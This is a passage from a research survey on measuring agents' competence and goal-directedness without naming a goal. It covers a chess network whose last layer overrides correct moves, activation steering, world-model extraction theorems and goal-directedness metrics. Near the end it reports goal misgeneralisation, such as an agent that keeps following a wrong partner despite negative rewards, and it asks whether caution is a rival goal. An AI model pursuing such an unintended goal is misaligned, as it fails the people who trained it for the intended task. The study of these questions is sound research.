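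In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the network still ranked the correct move first after its last exchange of information between squares, so only the final feed-forward step could have displaced it.

### What the network's own evaluation shows

In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the network's value output estimated a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the move the network chose. It seems that the network could identify the correct move but played another.

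But the researchers obtained these values by making each move on the board and running the network again. In the puzzle position itself, the value output gave average chances of 21.6% for a win, 42.1% for a draw and 36.3% for a loss. After the correct move, the chance of a win was 75.6%. The network recognises the win once someone has played the first move, but the network alone does not try moves and compare the results, which is a step of search.

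### Steering against safe play

To find out why the network drops the solution, Sandmann and colleagues used an older version of the chess engine Stockfish, which scores concepts such as king safety and threats against pieces. For each layer, they calculated how much its preferred moves would change each score on average. Early and middle layers favoured attacking moves, while later layers increasingly favoured moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

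They then used ordinary positions rather than puzzles to look for the direction in the activations that would make the network put less weight on the opponent's threats. Adding this direction after the fourteenth layer recovered 71.7% of forgotten puzzles not used to choose the edit. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same edit raised the share solved from 88.6% to about 92.5%, with 519 puzzles gained and 129 lost. Random directions helped much less.

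This is strong evidence that caution contributes to the failures, but it doesn't mean that the network had already found a solution to every recovered puzzle. The edit also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Puzzles tend to reward attacking play, so a general push towards aggression would produce correct answers even where the network had never found one.

The researchers checked whether the edit merely favours captures, checks and sacrifices. Concepts closely tied to these moves tended to work better for steering, but three of the four safety-related concepts worked considerably better than this tendency would explain. In another test, they steered after the third layer, towards moves that make the opponent's king more vulnerable. Most of the benefit for forgotten puzzles still appeared in the final layer, which suggests that steering this early mainly weakens the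 override and does little to strengthen the solution beforehand.

### Whether caution is a heuristic or a goal

The preference for safe play could be a flawed heuristic for winning, or it could be a separate goal that the network pursues even when doing so lowers its chance of winning.

The policy learns to copy the results of a search, so it might have learned these safe moves because the search produced them. Sandmann and colleagues tested this by running the training search on every forgotten puzzle. On average, 93.1% of the search's visits went to the correct move, and the correct move was the most visited in 99.4% of puzzles. If these positions had occurred in training, the network would have learned to play the solution. The caution must have carried over from ordinary positions, where it usually helps.

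This rules out a faulty training target as the explanation, but not a rival goal. In CoinRun, the reward also clearly favoured the coin, but the agent still learned to run to the right.

The value output does not settle whether the network missed the win or saw it and declined it for safety. The network predicts only a 21.6% chance of winning in the puzzle position, which fits a misjudgement. However, Sandmann and colleagues show that this prediction reflects the moves the network is likely to play. Averaging the values after each move, weighted by the policy's probabilities, gives a similar figure of 23.0%. A network that was going to decline the win for any reason would therefore also predict a low chance of winning.

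The heuristic explanation still seems better. The last layer makes the network fail these puzzles but raises its overall rating by about 600 points, as we would expect if caution usually helps it win. A more direct test would use positions where the safe move and the winning move differ and the network has correctly recognised the win in advance. If it still chose the safe move, caution would look more like something it values.

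### Hidden competence and the ability to act

Researchers who look only at behaviour would underestimate what these networks compute. But when an observer reads the right answer from a network's activations, some of the competence needed to get that answer may come from the observer.

| Agent | What it does alone | What it does after steering | What an observer can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B in Grid | chooses the best move in 41% of states and solves 14% of test mazes | solves 30% of test mazes | the best move in 98% of states |
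| Leela on 10,000 puzzles | solves 88.6% | solves about 92.5% | about 93%, if the observer always picks the right layer |

The last figure for Leela follows from the published percentages, which imply that about 450 of the 10,000 puzzles were forgotten. To reach that figure, the observer would have to know which layer to trust in each puzzle, and that requires knowing the answer. Using the fourteenth layer every time would make the network a much weaker player. In Grid, the probe learned from shortest paths that the researchers had calculated for 1,200 mazes. An agent that followed the probe would benefit from that information as well as from its own computation.

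Another way to test whether an agent lacks only the link between what it knows and what it does is to give it the information it failed to use. Sobotka and colleagues calculated that acting optimally on the beliefs they decoded would have improved the models' payoffs in about 95% of games. But when they wrote those beliefs into the prompt, the models did not consistently play better. So part of the models' difficulty was working out a good action from a belief, which is a missing skill rather than unused knowledge.

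Leela's case is different because the network normally works inside a search, which still solves the forgotten puzzles if it has enough time. The override only makes this take longer. The engine, which runs the network repeatedly, therefore has an ability that the network lacks when choosing a move alone, even though the weights are the same. Researchers measuring competence have to state which of these systems they tested.

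## Turning the evidence into a measure and finding where a goal enters

A mechanic can put an engine on a test bench and measure its power without knowing where the car will go. A goal-free measure of competence would do something similar for an agent. It would have to meet three conditions:

- it gives a number without anyone naming a goal;
- it can compare agents that pursue different goals;
- it predicts how well an agent will do at goals that nobody has tried yet.

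The first two conditions are easy to meet, but the third is harder. Counting a network's parameters gives a number for any network, whatever its goal, but that number doesn't reliably predict whether a maze mouse could reach an unfamiliar square. Someone has to choose new goals to test such a prediction, which is fine if the measure already has a value. Similarly, a mechanic can test an engine's power on a hill, although power is defined without reference to hills. Choosing goals is a problem when the measure has no value until someone has chosen them.

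### Six measures of what happens inside a network

The experiments on trained networks suggest at least six measures. A goal can enter each one through the labels a probe learns to predict, the states in which researchers test the agent, the score, or the agent's training. The table is an original analysis, not a summary of the studies' conclusions about their own measures.

| Measure | Labels | Test states | Score | Training |
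|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in decoding the agent's own future actions | No goal, since they record what the agent did | Goal enters, since the agent reaches these states while pursuing its usual goal | No goal | Goal enters |
| Accuracy in decoding the best move | Goal enters, since "best" means best for winning or arriving | Goal enters in chess, where each puzzle has a winning move | No further goal | Goal enters |
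| Plan length (how many moves ahead the evidence reaches) | Depends on which moves the probe predicts | Goal enters, since researchers pick positions with long solutions | No goal, unless longer counts as better | Goal enters |
| Loss after ablation | None | Goal enters, since the levels and puzzles have solutions | Goal enters if the loss is in success, but not if it is a change in action probabilities | Goal enters |
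| Retargetability | None | Goals enter, since researchers choose the targets | Goals enter, since the score is progress towards each target | Goal enters, and limits which targets work |
| Speed at which a recurrent state settles | None | Goal enters, since each maze has a goal square | No goal | Goal enters |

Training appears in every row because an agent learns the computations that help it earn reward. A mouse that always found its cheese in one corner had little reason to learn to track cheese elsewhere. This limits how far any measure can predict performance on very different goals, though it doesn't rule out a goal-free measure.

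Ablation can also mislead because a large drop in performance may reflect the network's fragility rather than the removed component's usual contribution. And if the network has a backup for a component, removing the original may not reduce performance, even if the original normally contributes a lot.

### When a predictable agent beats a capable one

Labels that record the agent's own behaviour look like the most promising way to avoid naming a goal, but a measure built on them gives higher scores to predictable behaviour, even when it follows a bad plan.

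Two invented robots start at A1 on an open 5 by 5 grid. The first loops forever through A2, B2, B1 and back to A1. The second can reach any square by a shortest route. When two moves start equally short routes, it picks one at random after the researcher has recorded its activations.

The second robot makes four moves up and four to the right to get from A1 to E5. It tosses a coin to choose each move until it reaches row 5 or column E, and the remaining moves are then forced. On average, it makes 5.8 moves by coin toss and 2.2 forced moves. A perfect probe would correctly predict half of the coin-toss moves and all of the forced ones, or about 5.1 of the 8 moves.

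| | Circling robot | Route-finding robot |
|---|---|---|
| Next moves that a perfect probe predicts | 100% | 64% |
| Other squares the robot can reach | 3 of 24 | 24 of 24 |

The probe ranks the robots in the wrong order. The Sokoban study subtracts the accuracy of a baseline probe that sees only the raw grid. Doing the same here would correct the ranking, because the circling robot's moves are obvious from its position. It would not help with a robot that worked out intricate routes on a mirror image of the real map and kept walking into walls, because that robot's moves would be hard to predict from the grid but easy to predict from its activations.

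Plan length fails in the same way, since a probe could predict the circling robot's moves a thousand steps ahead. Labelling the best move instead would rank the robots correctly, but someone would first have to decide where they should go. The second row of the table makes the route-finding robot look better, but using it still means deciding that the robots should be good at reaching squares.

### How quickly the network makes up its mind

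A measure that uses no labels avoids this problem. In *HRM-Agent*, Dang and Rawlinson (2025) trained a small recurrent network (about 500,000 parameters) to reach a goal square in mazes where doors open and close at random. The network runs several internal steps before each move. It reached the goal in about 99% of episodes, usually by an efficient route.

Dang and Rawlinson compared a version of the network that carried its internal state over from one move to the next with a version that started each move from a random state. After each internal step, they measured how far the state was from its final value for that move, as the mean squared difference between activations. In randomly generated mazes, the version that carried its state over settled faster. Its state was also further from its final value when a door had just changed than when nothing had. They take this as evidence that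 the state contains a path to the goal, which the network reuses as it moves.

That is plausible, but they did not decode the state, and a map of the maze would also stay useful from one move to the next and change when a door closed.

Settling speed would make a poor measure of competence, because a network that ignored the maze and always stepped left could settle immediately. Dang and Rawlinson warn that faster convergence can be harmful, especially early in training, and the Sokoban agent solved more levels when it was given more thinking time. The raw distances are also hard to compare between networks. Multiplying every activation in the state by 10 and adjusting the weights to compensate would make the squared distances 100 times larger without changing the behaviour.

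### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

A different approach is to test an agent on so many goals that no single one matters much. Richens and colleagues use this approach to prove that sufficiently general agents contain world models.

The environment has finitely many states, each reachable from every other, at least two actions, and transition probabilities that do not change over time. A simple goal specifies some states or actions and whether they must occur now, at the next step, or eventually. A sequence of n simple goals has depth n, and a composite goal lets the agent satisfy any one of several sequences. The agent must meet a regret bound, meaning that its failure rate relative to the best possible agent is at most δ for every composite goal up to depth n.

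The theorem limits the error in the estimate of P, the probability that an action in one state leads to a given next state. For P = 0.5, keeping the error to at most 0.05 requires a depth of at least 224 when δ is 0.1, or 2,001 when δ is 0.9, to be guaranteed by the theorem. So even an agent with a tenth of the best possible success rate must encode the environment accurately if it maintains that rate on long enough goals. However, the agent need not have learned much about rare transitions, because the error can be large relative to a small P.

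The proof includes a procedure for extracting the estimate. Suppose the floor at C3 is slippery, and moving right from there leads to D3 with probability 0.7. The tester does not know this probability. The tester asks the robot to try the move 10 times, returning to C3 after each attempt. The robot may pursue either the goal that at most r attempts succeed or the goal that more than r succeed. Each goal requires a different first action, so the robot's first move shows which goal it chose.

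| r | Chance of at most r successes | Chance of more than r successes | Better goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | more than 5 |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | more than 6 |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | at most 7 |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | at most 8 |

An optimal robot switches goals at r = 7, so the tester can infer that P lies between about 0.65 and 0.74. More attempts would narrow the range. A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 could switch at 6, 7 or 8, so its choices would give a less precise estimate.

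The theorem doesn't apply to agents that are good only at goals for the next step, because they need to know only which action is most likely to succeed. To get to D3, such an agent would move right whether the probabilities of success were 0.7 for right and 0.1 for up, or 0.3 for right and 0.1 for up.

Richens and colleagues also tested the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply. The procedure still recovered models with a low average error, which shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle goals of greater depth n.

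Unlike probing, which requires the agent's activations, this method needs only its choices. It can miss knowledge that a probe would find, for example when an agent has a good model but plans badly with it.

### Extending the result, and what the extension tests

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, provided their failure rate is below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that always chose between the two goals by tossing a coin would have at least half the best possible chance of success, yet its choices would contain no information.

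The paper also shows that the tester can use simpler goals. The tester can offer a choice between several successes in a row and several failures in a row, instead of counting successes. If an optimal agent prefers two successes to one failure, then P² is at least 1 − P, so P must be at least about 0.62. With enough such choices, the error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, which is faster than in the original theorem.

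In the extension to partly hidden environments, optimal performance still reveals the transition probabilities, even if every state looks the same to the agent. This is because the goals refer to the true states and set no time limit. The agent can wander at random until it happens to make the required attempts, so it only has to get its first choice between the two goals right. The paper acknowledges that a time penalty might make the result false, and that an agent would not need to know the environment if the goals referred to its observations.

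This seriously limits the test as a measure of competence. An agent could pass by comparing probabilities correctly and then moving at random, even if it could not find an efficient route anywhere.

### Many goals are still goals

Together, δ and n measure competence across a range of goals, but the score still depends on which goals the tester chooses. In the 20-state experiment, the score was an average over those goals. A robot that always reaches the 12 nearest squares and never the other 12 scores 50% if every square counts equally, but 90% if the tester draws nine out of ten targets from the nearby squares.

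Averaging equally over every possible reward function does not solve the problem, because every agent with one fixed policy then scores zero. Whatever the agent earns under a reward function R, it loses under −R. To get a useful average, the tester has to choose some goals to leave out or give less weight.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* instead keeps the goal fixed and varies the environment. It calls an agent robustly capable if, for one utility function, its policy is optimal after every possible change in the environment's probabilities.

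The procedure of Richens and colleagues is also hard to apply in practice, because it needs an agent that accepts goals as input, and the chess, Sokoban and maze networks were not built to do that. Researchers could try to supply the goals by editing, for example by writing two destinations into the mouse's cheese channels and seeing which one it heads for. None of the editing experiments tried to recover a world model this way, and the edits are probably too unreliable for it currently.

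Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) object in *World Models in Pieces* that no realistic agent meets a regret bound for all goals. They prove that if an agent is not optimal and its policy depends only on the current state and the goal, then for any bound with δ below 1, the agent will violate it on some sufficiently deep goal. This can happen because small shortfalls multiply. An agent with 99% of the best possible chance at each of 500 independent subgoals has less than 1% of the best possible chance of completing them all.

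They propose testing one transition at a time, with goals whose best possible success rate depends only on that transition. Their bound on the error is

1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

For P = 0.7, n = 10 and δ = 0.1, this gives 0.08, compared with 0.23 from the original bound. The second term does not shrink as n grows, so the original bound is tighter for very deep goals. Their algorithm also takes the true probability as an input and checks the agent against it, so it can certify what an agent has learned about a known environment. Someone still has to decide which transitions matter, and Lu and colleagues would choose those critical to particular tasks.

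### Comparing agents by their world models

World models can also be read from inside an agent. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, do this for agents that learn Q-values, which are estimates of the future reward from taking each action in each state. For a goal g, consistent Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a, g) = E[ r(s′, g) + γV(s′, g) ]

Here s′ is the next state, r is the reward there, V is the value of continuing from there, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. Reinforcement learning usually finds Q-values that fit a given environment, but the researchers keep the agent's Q-values fixed and look for an environment that fits them.

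One goal may not be enough to identify where an action leads. Suppose reaching E5 is worth 1 and γ is 0.9. D3 and C4 are both three steps from E5, so both are worth 0.9³, or 0.73. An observer who sees only this value can't tell whether an action leads to D3 or C4. The values for reaching E1 distinguish them, because D3 is three steps from E1 and worth 0.73, while C4 is five steps away and worth 0.59. Letcher and colleagues prove that, in a finite environment without randomness, one goal is enough for almost all reward functions. With randomness, an observer may need as many goals as there are states.

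Their main experiment used Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints. They trained agents to move the fingertip to four positions and extracted a world model from the Q-values. The Q-values were rough, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the model's error was 0.00012. The researchers then used the model to train new policies for goals the agents had not been trained on, such as reaching a particular velocity. These policies were close to optimal in the real environment.

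They repeated this with networks of different sizes. Agents that earned more reward on their training goals had more accurate world models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between reward and model error. Their models also produced better policies for the unseen goals (rank correlation 0.95). In a second environment, MountainCar, they trained one agent to reach certain positions and another to reach certain velocities. The two agents' world models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true environment.

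This comes closer to meeting the three conditions than anything in the audit table. A world model's error can be defined without reference to a goal and compared across agents trained on different goals, and in Reacher it predicted performance on new goals. But extracting the world model requires the reward functions the agent was trained on, so goals still enter at that step. It also matters which states the error is averaged over.

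The larger problem is that the researchers' own planning procedure produced the new policies. The experiment shows what someone could do with the agent's knowledge, but the agent itself might be unable to reach a requested velocity. Two agents with the same world model could differ greatly in how well they plan with it, so the model's accuracy measures an agent's knowledge but only part of its competence. The correlations also come from agents of one type in one environment. The two MountainCar models share most of their errors, so part of their similarity may come from the extraction method or the network design rather than from what the agents learned.

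### Dividing performance by capability

The remaining proposals rely on behaviour. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate what a model can do from how fully it uses its abilities for a given task. They define goal-directedness as

GD = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of capabilities − random score)

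where each score is an average. A value of 1 means the model does as well as its capabilities allow, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

In one task, a model has to choose two blocks and stack them into the tallest possible tower. It can measure the blocks any number of times, but each measurement is noisy. To estimate its capability, the researchers separately ask it to measure single blocks. They then simulate the towers it would build if it made errors of the same size and always picked the two blocks it estimated to be tallest.

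Suppose the blocks are 6, 8 and 9 cm tall. A random pair averages 15.3 cm and the best pair is 17 cm. Two models build towers that average 16.1 cm. The first measures accurately when measuring is its only task, and the simulation gives it 16.8 cm. Its goal-directedness is (16.1 − 15.3) / (16.8 − 15.3), or about 0.5. The second measures badly even when measuring is its only task, and the simulation gives it 16.1 cm, so its goal-directedness is 1.

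Most of the models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic that Everitt and colleagues tested in spring 2025 were not fully goal-directed. They often took too few measurements when measuring was only a step in a larger task. The formula divides out competence, but the subtasks name goals just as the task does. A model that is careless on the subtasks too will therefore look less capable than it is, and so more goal-directed.

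Internal evidence could improve the estimate of capability. Probes on language models in small mazes found the best move much more often than the models chose it, so an estimate from behaviour alone might be too low. But part of that gap could reflect what the probe had learned, and counting that part as the model's capability would make the model look less goal-directed than it is.

### Predicting behaviour from possible goals

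In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) measure how much better one can predict an agent's actions by assuming that it is optimising some utility function than by guessing at random. They consider every level of success at optimising that function, from the worst possible to the best, and use the level that predicts the actions best.

In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction gives the cheese direction a probability of 0.8. Its average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50, compared with ln 0.5, or −0.69, for guessing at random. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

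Multiplying the utility function by a constant does not change the score, which helps in comparing agents. But a mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because its behaviour is equally predictable from the cheese's position. MacDermott and colleagues suggest a correction that makes the score negative for an agent that does worse than random. The maximum score also rises with the number of decisions and available actions, so scores from different environments cannot be compared directly.

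If the goal is unknown, the researcher can search a class of utility functions for the one that best predicts the agent's behavior. The result then depends on the class. If the class includes functions that reward whatever the agent does in each state, every deterministic agent gets the maximum score, including the circling robot. A contrived reward function can explain any policy for the same reason.

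A researcher could use internal evidence to narrow the class of utility functions. If a maze network's activations track cheese but not gems, those about gems become less plausible. Internal evidence could also distinguish a mouse that plans a route from one that follows a table, even though the two would receive the same score for the same moves.

### Measuring the effort of retraining

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) provisionally defines capability. A model is capable of a task in some setting if tuning it to do the task well there is quick compared with training it from scratch. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it does the corresponding task well without tuning. Neither definition requires the model to represent a goal internally.

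In one of Shah and colleagues' examples, an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that took the wrong order, the agent kept following, even though it received negative rewards and could observe them. It still avoided obstacles well. Shah and colleagues count this as goal misgeneralisation only if the agent is also capable of the intended task in the new setting. The CoinRun study's definition doesn't have this requirement and applies only to reinforcement learning.

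The definition of capability suggests a measure: how much less training an existing agent needs to learn a task than a new agent does. If a new agent needs 50 million steps and the existing one needs 2 million, the reduction is 96%. This measure can reveal a skill that an agent never shows, but the tester has to choose the task in advance, and the result depends on the tuning method. Internal evidence would help show whether tuning redirected an existing skill or built a new one. In the Craftax experiments, transplanting a small share of the tuned weights was enough to change which task the agent pursued.

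A commenter under *2-D Robustness* proposed inferring a reward function and counting a new system's training steps, hoping to make such a measure less dependent on human judgement. With this method, no person has to name the goal, but a goal still has to be inferred.

Researchers who infer a reward function from behaviour can get the wrong one, because they have to assume how the behaviour depends on it. They might assume, for example, that the agent is optimal or that it makes better choices more often than worse ones. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* points out that the usual assumptions are much simpler than real human behaviour and could cause systematic errors. The same risk applies to trained networks. If the grid robot gets stuck at B5 on its way to the charger, a method that assumes optimal behaviour may infer that B5 was its goal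 and that it got there competently.

The count of training steps is also misleading. Suppose a robot had memorised an arbitrary move for each of 10,000 squares. The inferred reward function might just reward those moves. A new system would take a long time to learn them all, so the robot would appear highly competent even though it achieves no recognisable outcome. Examining its activations could expose this, because they would contain no partial routes, and adding a wall would not lead the robot to form any.
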